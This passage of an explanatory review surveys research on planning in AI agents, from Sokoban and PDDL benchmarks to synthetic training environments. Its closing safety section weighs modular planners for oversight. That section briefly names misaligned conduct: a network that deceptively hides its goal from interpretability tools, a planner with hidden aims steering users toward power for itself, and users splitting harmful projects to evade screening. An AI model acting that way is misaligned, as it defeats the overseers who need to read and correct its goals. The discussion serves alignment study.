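*Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that is trained without a goal. An agent wanders through a maze at random, and a network learns from pairs of observations how likely such wandering is to lead from one place to another after various numbers of steps. A separate model predicts the immediate result of each action. Given a goal, the agent takes the action whose predicted result makes reaching the goal more likely, then observes again and repeats. The same network can be used for any goal in that maze, and the agent can find its way over long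 distances.

This is the reverse of the Procgen test, with new goals in a familiar layout. It shows that a planner can plan for many goals without any training on them, as long as another part of the system has learned the environment. But that knowledge applies only to that environment. For realistic indoor scenes, Kong and colleagues trained a separate model for each scene, using a random walk of 8 million steps in that scene.

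### How many Sokoban puzzles it takes

Two years before the MuZero experiment, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019) trained the DRC, the network that learned to plan in Sokoban without a separate world model, on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 puzzles. They compared the standard version with a smaller one that runs a single layer once per move.

Trained on 900,000 puzzles, the standard network solved 99% of new ones after a billion steps of practice. Bush and colleagues trained their copy for a quarter as long, and it solved 97.3%. With 10,000 training puzzles, the standard network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new puzzles than on its training puzzles, while the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. The standard network memorized less despite being larger, perhaps because it had enough capacity to learn a general method.

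With only 1,000 puzzles, the networks did worse even on the puzzles they trained on. Guez and colleagues think that a larger set contains enough easy puzzles for an untrained network to start learning, and that solving those prepares it for harder ones. Part of the benefit of variety may therefore be that it makes learning easier, whatever the agent learns.

As in the later work on the DRC, extra thinking time before the first move improved results, with up to ten thinking steps raising success on medium-difficulty puzzles by about 5%. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked this effect through training on 900,000 puzzles. It appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then kept growing on hard puzzles but shrank on medium ones. Since the set of puzzles never changed, the growth on hard puzzles came from practice and isn't evidence that more varied puzzles make a network benefit more from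 thinking time.

Denser coverage can't fully explain the DRC's success. It trained on puzzles with four boxes, yet its success fell by only 3.5 percentage points on puzzles with seven, compared with 18.5 for the smaller network. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the DRC's method also works on boards two to three times the area of those in training. A better world model is also unlikely to explain the DRC's success, because Sokoban's rules are few and the same in every puzzle, so 1,000 puzzles should be plenty to learn them. A better planner is therefore the most plausible explanation, which makes Sokoban the best evidence that varied training can improve planning itself. The result offers less support for modular planning, because the DRC's planner is spread through its network and serves a single goal.

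Agents with planning built into their design did worse in the same tests:

| Agent | New puzzles solved after a billion steps |
|---|---|
| DRC | 99% |
| A large standard image-processing network | 96% |
| An agent that simulates possible futures with a learned model | 84% |
| A network built to imitate value calculations like those in the corridor | 56% |

These were early designs, and an earlier paper had reported 90% for the agent that simulates futures, under somewhat different training. On the hardest puzzles, explicit search, where the planning is visible, did better but took at least twelve times as long. A tree search guided by the smallest version of the DRC solved 94% of them in 10 hours, while a larger version of the DRC alone solved 80% in less than 48 minutes.

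### Millions of tasks, and new combinations of rules

Later experiments used far more tasks. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent called AdA in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task combines a physical layout with a game, which consists of a goal and some rules. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The agent receives a description of its goal, but some rules may be hidden, so it has to experiment. It can attempt the same task several times and remember what happened.

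The team compared two sets of tasks:

| | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Layouts | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Games | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Combinations | 200 million | 25 billion |

Agents that trained on the larger set scored higher on new tasks. The gain was greatest on the tasks that were hardest for them, and it was greater for a large network than for a small one. Each result comes from a single training run. Both layouts and games became more varied, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

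AdA comes closer to task generalization than MuZero did in Procgen, because its test tasks include combinations of goals and rules that it never saw in training, though they all use the same set of objects and conditions as the training tasks. One of 30 hand-designed tasks required using an object as a tool to move another object. Human players managed it, but AdA failed. Such situations are extremely rare in its training world. Here, denser coverage seems to best explain what AdA can do, since adding billions of tasks doesn't help with a skill that almost none of them require.

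Having many tasks also helps less if the agent learns nothing from most of them. AdA did much worse when it trained on randomly drawn tasks than when a program selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. A developer who wants to improve a planner with varied training would therefore need a way to select tasks as well as the environments.

AdA has a world model that predicts four steps ahead, but uses it only in training. When it acts, its policy chooses each move without searching. AdA's improvement therefore shows that varied training can also help an agent with no separate planner.

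Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, give another example of this. Their agent has no planner or world model and learns with PPO, the standard algorithm from earlier sections. It trains on randomly generated two-dimensional machines made of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. In every level, the aim is to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. Many random levels are trivial or impossible, so a program estimates how much the agent could learn from each with the formula

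p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's current success rate. A level that it solves half the time scores 0.25, one that it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09, and one that it always or never solves scores zero. The agent trains on the levels with the highest scores.

After 5 billion steps, Matthews and colleagues tested the agent on 74 levels designed by people. It solved most of the small ones and some of the medium ones without further training, but improved only slowly and unevenly on the large ones. The training generator could in principle have produced any of these levels, and the goal never changes, so this is procedural generalization within the training range. The main results also track the agent over training, so they don't show how much of its improvement came from variety and how much from practice.

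In one level, which resembles the corridor, a car has to drive away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the target. The agent with varied training had never seen the level but reached the target about 5% of the time, and a little extra training made it reliable. It didn't need a planner, because varied training led to occasional successes that ordinary training could build on. This happened on only 2 of the 74 levels.

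*Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts, 2026) reports a small experiment that suggests when varied training leads a network to learn reusable parts. Each simple task paired a feature to look at, such as colour or shape, with a finger to respond with. Three features and three fingers made nine possible tasks. The networks trained on three or six of these, then attempted three new ones. After training on three, every kind of network got about 24% of the answers right. After six, an ordinary network got 49% right, while networks that can attend to the feature and the finger separately got between 66% and 95%.

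These networks don't plan, but as with MuZero's extra exercises, a better design helped little until training was varied enough. The choice of combinations mattered as well as their number, because the networks did better when shared features and fingers linked all the training tasks together. This supports the previous section's idea that developers should vary goals and environments independently.

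### A planner that picks its own checkpoints

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a thesis, compares results with and without planning at every level of variety, which the MuZero experiment did not do. It tests an agent called Skipper on a 12×12 grid, where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. At the start of an attempt, Skipper proposes 32 situations it might pass through and keeps 12 that are well spread out as checkpoints. It estimates how hard it is to get from each checkpoint to the others, which gives it a small map. It then calculates the value of each checkpoint in rounds, as in the corridor, and heads for the best one. It chooses again when it arrives or after eight steps.

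Skipper and an agent without planning trained on 1, 5, 25, 50, 100 or unlimited grids, with 20 runs each. Zhao calls these grids tasks, but they differ only in layout. In the unlimited condition, every attempt used a new grid. Lava filled about 40% of the cells in training and between 25% and 55% in the tests, so some test grids were noticeably harder than a typical training grid.

Both agents got better at new grids as the number of training grids rose. With 50 training grids, Skipper did clearly better. The agent without planning did well on those 50 grids but badly on new ones, which suggests that it had memorized the training grids. It did about as well as Skipper only when every attempt used a new grid, which Zhao points out is rarely possible outside a simulator.

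With a moderate number of training environments, the separate planner did better than the unrestricted agent, so the alignment tax was negative. With unlimited environments, the tax was about zero. More variety let the unrestricted agent catch up with the planner, whereas the second claim predicts the reverse. A company that can generate unlimited training environments would lose little by using a planner like Skipper, but would have no performance reason to prefer it.

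Skipper's results also depend on how it divides up the problem. When trained on a single grid, it did badly even during training, probably because it couldn't learn to distinguish features of the grid from features of its own position. Two other planning agents, LEAP and Director, did worse than Skipper when trained on 50 grids. Director performs well in a single environment, but its performance fell quickly as Zhao added more. Having a planner is therefore not enough for an agent to benefit from varied training.

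Skipper chooses a checkpoint with a fixed calculation, so varied training can't improve this planning step. Training can only improve the proposed checkpoints, the estimated distances between them and the policy that walks from one to the next. Zhao tested two of these parts by replacing them with perfect versions. The results suggest that errors in both the map and the walking limited Skipper's performance, and with both replaced it succeeded every time. In this system, a better world model and better basic skills explain the gains from varied training.

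Some of Skipper's lead may not come from planning. Its walking policy uses only a few relevant patches of the grid, and when Zhao gave it the whole grid, it became much worse at new layouts. A version that always headed straight for the final goal learned more slowly than normal Skipper but eventually caught up. But Skipper did significantly better when it drew a new map each time it replanned, which suggests that good planning helps too. When one action in ten was random, the performance of the agent without planning dropped most, falling below even Director's.

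### The same amount of data, spread over more shapes

Of the systems tested in varied environments, the one in *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to modular planning. It pushes a block across a table towards a target position shown in an image. A standard optimization program looks for actions that the world model predicts will produce a situation matching the image. The program works the same way for every goal and has no learned parts, so any gain from varied training must come from the world model or from denser coverage.

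The researchers trained world models on recordings of one, two or four block shapes and held the number of training updates constant. The most useful comparison is between training on 16,000 recordings of one shape and training on 4,000 recordings of each of four shapes. They also tested a version that updates the world model once after each short sequence of actions, using the difference between what the model predicted and what happened.

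| 16,000 recordings | Familiar shapes | New shapes | Familiar shapes, with updates | New shapes, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shape | 44% | 29% | 77% | 46% |
| Four shapes | 51% | 36% | 81% | 52% |

Spreading the recordings over four shapes raised success in every column by 4 to 7 percentage points. For new shapes, the researchers can't rule out coverage as the cause, because a model that has seen four shapes is more likely to have seen one like the test shape. For example, the seven shapes include both a T and a small T. When Wang and colleagues converted the model's predictions back into images, a new shape sometimes came out as a similar one from training. This is weak evidence for coverage, because the program that drew the images had only learned to draw the training shapes.

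Coverage explains the result for familiar shapes less well, because the model trained on four shapes did better on them with only a quarter as many recordings of each. It had probably learned something general about how objects move when pushed. More recordings of the same shapes helped less. Even with four times as much data, or 16,000 recordings of each of the four shapes, success on new shapes without updates was only 38%.

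Updating the world model during use raised success more than varied training did. With updates, a model trained on 2,000 recordings of one shape did better on new shapes than the best model without updates, which had trained on 64,000 recordings of four shapes. Each update added at most a few hundredths of a second.

After training on 25 maze layouts, the same system reached the goal in 53% of attempts in new mazes. This rose to 79% when Wang and colleagues let it update a well-chosen part of its world model as it moved. The planner was the same in both cases, so the earlier failures came mostly from an inaccurate model of the new maze.

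## Tests with language models on unfamiliar planning problems

A new Procgen level has a new map but the same rules. To test whether a planner can handle new rules, researchers need problems with exactly stated rules and solutions that a program can check. They can write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language for planning problems.

### A three-block problem in PDDL

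A PDDL problem consists of two files. The domain file lists the facts that can be true and the actions an agent can take. The task file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. In Blocksworld, the best-known domain, a hand stacks blocks on a table. The task below extends an example from Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, and asks for a tower with a on b and b on c:

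```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (handempty)
       (clear a) (on-table a)
       (clear b) (on-table b)
       (clear c) (on-table c))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

A block is clear if nothing is on top of it. The domain file defines each action by its preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and its effects. For example:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
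  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The shortest plan has four steps: pick up b, stack it on c, pick up a, and stack it on b. An agent that starts by putting a on b achieves half the goal immediately, but then has to take a off again because it can't pick up b while a is on top.

A classical planner such as Fast Downward reads both files and searches for a plan. A separate program, VAL, can then check that the plan satisfies every precondition and reaches the goal. Such a planner is close to the ideal of modular planning because it takes its goal from outside, works in any domain that someone has written in the right form, and searches in steps that people can inspect and limit.

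A new arrangement of blocks tests procedural generalization. A new domain, such as delivering packages by truck, tests task generalization.

### A model that writes the plan itself

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters to read the two files and write a plan. They generated 40,000 problems with correct plans, 4,000 from each of ten domains, and kept a fifth for validation. They then tested the model on 1,000 new problems from the same domains and 500 from two new ones, Rover and Briefcase.

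| Training | Valid plans in the ten familiar domains | Valid plans in the two new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 0% |
| Arbitrary symbols instead of meaningful names | 71.4% | 0% |
| Plans in a shorter format | 72.2% | 0% |
| Shorter format, then rewards based on VAL's verdict | 78.1% | 0% |

The changes to names and format did not alter the underlying problems, but they greatly changed some scores. Removing step numbers and brackets from the plans cut the model's success in Blocksworld from 90% to 4%. Replacing names with arbitrary symbols cut it from 98% to 0% in a domain called Maintenance. A model that had learned a general method of planning would depend much less on such details.

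The rewards reinforced any plan that worked, whether or not it matched the one in the training data. A valid plan scored 1, a well-formed plan that missed the goal scored 0.1, and a plan that broke a precondition scored -0.1. The rewards brought Blocksworld back to 92% but made no difference in the new domains.

When the model failed there, it still wrote correct PDDL, gave actions the right kinds of objects and rarely broke a precondition, but it went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. It had apparently learned something general about which actions are possible, but not how to choose among them.

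This result counts against the idea that training on ten varied domains will produce a reusable planner. It doesn't refute the claim about varied training, because Belcamino and colleagues didn't vary the number of domains. They suggest that transferable planning may need far more domains or a larger model. The test also used only two new domains, which is a small sample however many problems each contains.

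### A model that calls a planner

*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes HALO, a system in which a language model drafts PDDL files from a user's ordinary-language description of a problem. The planner Fast Downward then searches for a plan, and VAL checks it. If there is an error, an orchestrator reads the error messages and picks one of 21 repair routines, such as removing an invented fact or adding one missing from the starting state. The planner then tries again, for up to ten rounds.

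The orchestrator is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 2,000 runs by a stronger model, all of which ended in a valid plan. Simple rules handle the obvious cases, such as a syntax error, so the model makes only the harder choices. On the 11 training domains, which include scheduling problems and puzzles, HALO solved between 88.8% and 95.8% of problems, depending on the group.

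Mangannavar and colleagues then trained the orchestrator on seven domains and tested it on the other four. Success fell by no more than about 5 percentage points on problems from PlanBench, a common test of planning, and about 8 points on classical puzzles.

The contrast with Belcamino and colleagues' model, which scored zero, favours modular planning. That model failed at finding a plan for an unfamiliar goal, a task that HALO leaves to Fast Downward. HALO's orchestrator only has to recognize what is wrong with a description, and a missing fact causes much the same trouble in any domain.

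But the two experiments differ in almost every other way:

| | Belcamino and colleagues | Mangannavar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters, working with other language models |
| What it produces | A whole plan | The number of the next repair routine |
| Attempts | One, without feedback | Up to ten rounds, with error messages |
| Training domains | 10 | 7 |
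| New domains | 2 | 4 |
| What the result measures | Share of valid plans | Drop from the score in familiar domains |

The new domains were also new only to the orchestrator. The language models that write the PDDL had probably seen Blocksworld and similar puzzles in their own training. The largest drops came in disguised versions of Blocksworld and a delivery domain, and the ordinary versions of both were among the 11 domains. If the ordinary versions were in the training set, the orchestrator had been trained on the same problems under other names.

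HALO also doesn't show that a planner improves with varied training, because its planner, Fast Downward, doesn't learn. Like Skipper and the block-pushing system in the previous section, HALO has a fixed planning step, and training improves only its other parts.

### The same model with and without a planner

HALO builds on an earlier system that allows a fairer comparison. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports how several models perform on four PlanBench datasets, first alone and then with repair routines and a classical planner.

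| Model | Average success alone | Average success with a planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 97% | about 97% |

GPT-5.4 also did much worse alone than with the planner, which helped it solve every problem in three of the datasets and more than 90% in the fourth. The alignment tax of a separate planner was therefore negative or about zero on these problems, at least in success rate. Some of the gain may come from the error messages and repeated attempts, which the models didn't have when they worked alone.

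The planner can only solve the problem it receives. Suppose a model describes the corridor with the locked door but leaves out the lock. Fast Downward would return a plan to walk straight to the exit, and VAL would accept it as valid, because both programs use the same faulty description.

*ALPSBench* tests nine language models on writing PDDL for 24 new domains. The models usually produce correct syntax and plans that run, but those plans are rarely valid in the true domain. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) covers more familiar, classical domains. In most of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly always produce a usable problem file, but the files match the intended problem less consistently. A developer who uses a classical planner doesn't have to teach a network to search, but still needs an accurate description of the world, much as the game-playing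 agents needed an accurate world model.

### Frontier models against classical planners

For several years researchers had good evidence that language models couldn't plan reliably. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp overturned that conclusion in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which was revised in 2026 to add newer models. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. These are much harder than the problems in PlanBench, where Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. The new ones have up to 477, and some plans need more than 1,000 steps.

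The models had to write a complete plan without any tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. A disguised version of the problems replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

| Solver | Problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
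| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Stronger models depend less on familiar names. When the names were disguised, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Debnath and colleagues found a drop like DeepSeek-R1's in an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, which solved 27 of 40 small Blocksworld problems with normal names and 16 of the same 40 with meaningless ones.

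Disguising a problem doesn't necessarily make it unfamiliar. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. But recognition can't explain much of its success, because the model lost only seven of 141 problems in the four domains it never recognized, compared with seven of 104 in the four it did.

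In 2025 and 2026, an unrestricted model caught up with specialized planners that researchers had improved for decades. This removes some of the performance advantage that a separate planner gave weaker models, as the results for Gemini 3 Flash also suggest. The classical planner still needs far less computing power. It typically finds a plan within seconds on one processor core, whereas a large language model needs many specialized chips.

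The two kinds of solver also have different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in domains with repetitive plans, such as making sandwiches for children, where it solved 44 problems to Scorpion Maidu's 23. Scorpion Maidu did better at coordinating planetary rovers, where it solved 31 problems to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 16. Using the better solver in each domain would solve 279 of the 360 problems, 34 more than using Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. This gives developers a commercial reason to keep a separate planner, but not to rely on it for everything.

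Success on PDDL problems may not carry over to other unfamiliar puzzles. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on topology, or how things connect and enclose one another. GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 59.5% on reasoning tasks and 49.8% on planning tasks. On the easiest level, it scored 81.9% for planning, while people scored 99.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 19.2% for reasoning and 4.2% for planning. Its low reasoning score suggests that it often misunderstood the puzzles, in which case even an excellent planner would have failed.

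### Few examples, but a supplied method

Another way to get a network to plan, besides varied training, is to teach it a procedure. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to carry out a planning procedure one step at a time. At each step the network reads one instruction from an external memory, then writes its actions, the resulting situation and the next instruction. For Blocksworld, they supplied a simple procedure of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up.

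They trained the network on problems with 5 to 40 blocks and tested it on new ones:

| Training problems of each size | Success with 20 blocks | Success with 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 100% | 92% |
| 5 | 76% | 0% |

Futuhi and Sturtevant trained their network on 100 problems of each size, or 3,600 in total, close to the roughly 3,200 Blocksworld problems in Belcamino and colleagues' training data. The amount of data therefore doesn't explain why Futuhi and Sturtevant's network stayed accurate up to 40 blocks while the other network's accuracy collapsed when the format changed. Futuhi and Sturtevant broke each solution into steps, so their network never had to produce a long plan at once or search through everything it had written so far.

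The researchers also taught a network depth-first search, a general method that follows one path until it reaches a dead end and then backs up. In mazes it had never seen, the network failed in one of 450 searches. When a language model 778 times larger took the network's place, it completed none.

This is encouraging for explicit planning, because a person can read every step the network writes. But the researchers trained and tested it on one kind of puzzle at a time, so the results don't show transfer to a new domain. They also supplied the method, which an ordinary program could run without training. The approach would be more useful if a network could learn the rules of a messy environment while following a supplied search procedure.

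### Training in one environment and testing in others

PDDL problems are clearly defined, and the agent always knows the rules. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter language model in one of four less similar environments, then tested it in the other three. The environments were online shopping (WebShop), Sokoban with one box, household tasks (ALFWorld) and laboratory experiments (SciWorld).

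The last column of the table shows the average change in success rate across those three environments. Before this training, the model succeeded between 14% and 38% of the time, depending on the environment.

| Training environment | Average length of a state, in characters | Average steps per attempt | Gain in the training environment, in points | Average change elsewhere, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
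| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

All 12 scores in unfamiliar environments fell, so better transfer here means a smaller loss. The losses were smallest after training in environments with both detailed states and long tasks. Realism didn't seem to matter. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, lowered the model's performance on laboratory tasks less than training on household tasks did, even though household tasks look much more like laboratory work.

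Four environments are too few to separate these causes from the other differences between the environments, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". Their measure of planning also mixes length with difficulty, because they count every failed attempt as lasting the maximum 50 steps.

They tested the effect of detailed states directly by adding irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to half of the training attempts. This raised the total score in the other environments in every case, by 6% to 43%, but only one of the 15 individual scores was higher than the starting model's. They didn't test plan length in a similar way, so the link between longer plans and better transfer remains a correlation.

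Reasoning step by step in writing did much to preserve performance outside the training environment, though it didn't always help within it. This gives developers a reason to keep planning visible. Later training also did less damage to skills in WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld when the model had first studied examples from all three. After training on Sokoban, for example, its success in WebShop fell by 11%, compared with 56% without those examples. The examples didn't include Sokoban, and the model's skills there fell by about a third after training on shopping or household tasks. Studying varied examples therefore protected the skills they covered without producing a skill that carried over to everything else.

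### Raising the number of environments

Language models can now write the code for new training environments, so laboratories can produce them in large numbers. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a 2026 position paper, distinguishes three things that developers might increase: recorded attempts, tasks under the same rules, and environments with different rules. It defines an environment as a set of rules that a computer can run, so a thousand Blocksworld problems would all be tasks in one environment.

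The most careful experiment comes from Apple. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, used a language model to write 64 apps for purposes such as shopping, finance and messaging. Each app has its own tools and a database that they read or change. The number of training tasks is

N = A × T × S

where A is the number of apps, T the number of different instructions per app, and S the number of starting databases for each instruction. A budget of 1,024 tasks could buy 64 apps with 16 instructions each, or 16 apps with 64 instructions each. It could also buy 16 apps with 16 instructions each and four databases per instruction.

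Szot and colleagues trained 849 models to imitate successful runs of a stronger model, using different mixtures of up to 458,752 tasks. They tested the models on other researchers' benchmarks, which had different apps and tools. As the budget grew, adding apps and databases became more valuable than adding instructions. A formula that included the mixture predicted the scores of the largest runs with an average error of 0.029 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.171 for a formula that counted only tasks.

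These comparisons keep the number of tasks fixed, so the benefit of variety doesn't come simply from more practice. The models also learned to handle tasks involving several apps, although every training task used only one.

Other reports point the same way but control less:

- *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 synthetic environments based on everyday situations. Agents that trained only in these environments generalized well to three outside benchmarks.
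- *EnvScaler* (2026) reports average gains of 8.67, 4.29 and 11.57 points on three tool-use benchmarks. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), its 191 environments brought steady gains as their number grew.
- The same survey describes a project with more than 45,000 software environments, in which each doubling brought a roughly equal gain on real software repairs. They all involve programming, so they're less varied than the number suggests.
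- *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares 20,000 synthetic problems from four coding environments with 25,000 real ones from programming contests. The synthetic problems led to better results on outside mathematics tests. Variety may be the reason, but the two sets also contain different kinds of problems.

### Separating planning from general skill

None of these experiments with synthetic environments isolates planning from other skills. An agent that trains on many apps may get better at reading documentation, filling in the details of a tool call or ignoring irrelevant records. Any of these would raise its success rate even if its planning did not improve.

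The agents also use a single model to plan and act, so their gains show that varied training helps an unrestricted agent but don't show whether it narrows the gap between such an agent and a separate planner.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, come closer to measuring planning itself. They put 1,040 questions about PDDL problems to open models with up to 27 billion parameters and looked for patterns in which questions each model got right. Two abilities explained the answers better than a single ability did. One is judging single actions, such as whether an agent without the key can open the corridor's door. The other is judging what is reachable, such as whether the agent can reach the exit, or whether every route to it requires the key.

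In the statistical model that fitted best, the chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question demands, and σ converts a difference into a probability. Suppose a model is 3 points above the demand on single actions and 2 points below it on reachability. Its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.12, or about 11%. If strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, the differences would add up to +1 and the chance would be 73%.

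Using larger models and having them reason in writing improved their judgement of single actions but barely affected their judgement of what is reachable. This fits the failures of Belcamino and colleagues' model, which produced legal actions that didn't lead to the goal. The result may not hold for frontier models, which are much larger and solve far harder problems. Huang and colleagues also used existing models without varying their training, so their results don't show whether training in more environments would improve the judgement of what is reachable.

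PDDL is well suited to testing directly whether varied training improves planning. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same total number of problems, drawn from 10, 100 or 1,000 domains, and test them in new domains. They could use VAL to count illegal actions separately from legal plans that miss the goal. If variety improves planning itself, legal plans that miss the goal should become rarer. Training a separate planner on the same problems would show whether it gains more from the variety than the model that does everything itself.

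## What a separate planner would change for safety

An alignment tax is justified only if the system becomes safer. The main safety benefit of a modular planner is that its goal is in a known place. An ordinary network stores whatever it has learned to pursue in the same weights as everything else, and the Sokoban agent showed that what a network learns to pursue can differ from what it was rewarded for. If a separate planner takes the goal as an input, people can read the goal, change it and check each plan against it.

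### Finding a search and giving it a new goal

Wentworth, who expects training to produce general-purpose search, has proposed a way to get the same benefit from a network that wasn't designed in separate parts. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) suggests that developers find the network's internal search process and its internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. They would then rewire the search to work towards that concept.

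This assumes that the network has a suitable concept and that its search accepts different goals. If both hold, the method would solve the inner alignment problem, in which a network learns to pursue something other than the goal its developers trained it for. Developers would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth would not trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

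The method also relies heavily on interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers mean. Wentworth expects developers would have to write the target in the network's own concepts. They would probably also have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, so that the network doesn't become misaligned first. A network that was already deceptive might hide its goal from their tools. The Sokoban agent was a much easier case because its memory was laid out like the game board.

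In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah points out that other safety methods can use weaker tools. For example, if two AI systems debate in front of a judge, one can tell the judge that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, and the judge doesn't need to know how the opponent's planning works.

A developer who builds the planner as a separate part doesn't have to find it inside the rest of the system. If the planner takes PDDL files as input, the goal is also easy to read. But if it uses a learned world model that represents situations as lists of numbers, someone must translate the goal into those numbers, and much of the interpretability problem returns.

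### What stays behind when the goal changes

Shah's main doubt is whether the search determines most of the result. A network limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but the result then depends mostly on how it came up with those plans, and giving the search a new goal may not change how it does so. Wentworth replied that a general planner can produce its own rules of thumb for a new goal, for instance by relaxing constraints.

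They then considered an agent that sets itself subgoals and calls the same search for each one, as an agent in the corridor might to fetch the key. Wentworth would replace only the goal of the outermost search and let the agent keep setting its own subgoals. Shah saw no strong reason this would fail in such an agent, but still expected real systems to be more specialized.

Another commenter gave the example of redirecting the search in Stockfish, a chess engine, to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning. Stockfish's rules for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames are designed for winning, so the engine would need new ones. The commenter compared the resulting gap in efficiency to that between support vector machines, an older kind of machine learning, and modern neural networks. Redirecting a search may therefore have a large alignment tax of its own.

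The reply was that large networks trained on diverse data learn more general techniques, which would still work if the goal changed. This repeats the claim about varied training, which the results from games and PDDL only partly support.

Old rules of thumb can also keep steering an agent toward an old goal after the goal has changed. Suppose a developer changes the corridor agent's goal from reaching the exit to reaching A, but leaves its table of values alone. The agent is in C with the key and searches one step ahead. Neither neighbouring cell is A, so it compares their old values, 0.81 for B and 1.00 for D, and steps right to D. From D, the exit now earns nothing, while C still has its old value of 0.90, so the agent steps back and continues to pace between C and D forever. An inspector who read only the goal would miss the problem.

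In this case the leftover goal only makes the agent useless, but a leftover preference for money or influence could be dangerous. To prevent this, developers could train the value function to take the goal as an input, or replace that function with an estimate of how hard it is to get from one situation to another. Kong and colleagues' maze agent uses such an estimate, which by itself doesn't favour any destination.

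### Goals, knowledge and plans from different suppliers

Developers could separate more than the planner. An agent needs goals, knowledge of its situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act, and a different system could supply each. For the trip to Lisbon, the user would set the goal, one service would report on flights and hotels, another would use the goal and the report to make a plan, and a third would make the bookings. People already divide agency in this way. For example, a company's board makes plans for a goal that comes from the company's legal form.

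With a separate planner, developers could test each part by itself and replace one without rebuilding the others. But passing everything relevant from one part to the next takes effort, as the agents with fixed plans showed. Parts that developers train together will probably also work better than parts from different suppliers. Knowledge is particularly hard to separate from planning, because an agent often has to plan how to find out what it needs to know.

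People can plan for goals they don't share, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. This suggests that a planner doesn't need aims of its own, although developers may find it hard to train a very capable one without giving it some by accident. They could also add hidden aims on purpose. Some biases would matter little, such as never suggesting breaking the law. A planner that steers its users' plans towards gaining power for itself would be far more worrying.

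A planner that accepts any goal would serve a burglar as well as a homeowner, so something else has to screen the goals or the finished plans. Screening is harder when the services are separate, because a user can divide a harmful project into parts that look harmless, and a service that receives only one part is unlikely to detect the harm. Separation may therefore reduce the risk from an AI system's own goals while increasing the risk from its users' goals.

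### Plans that fool their evaluator

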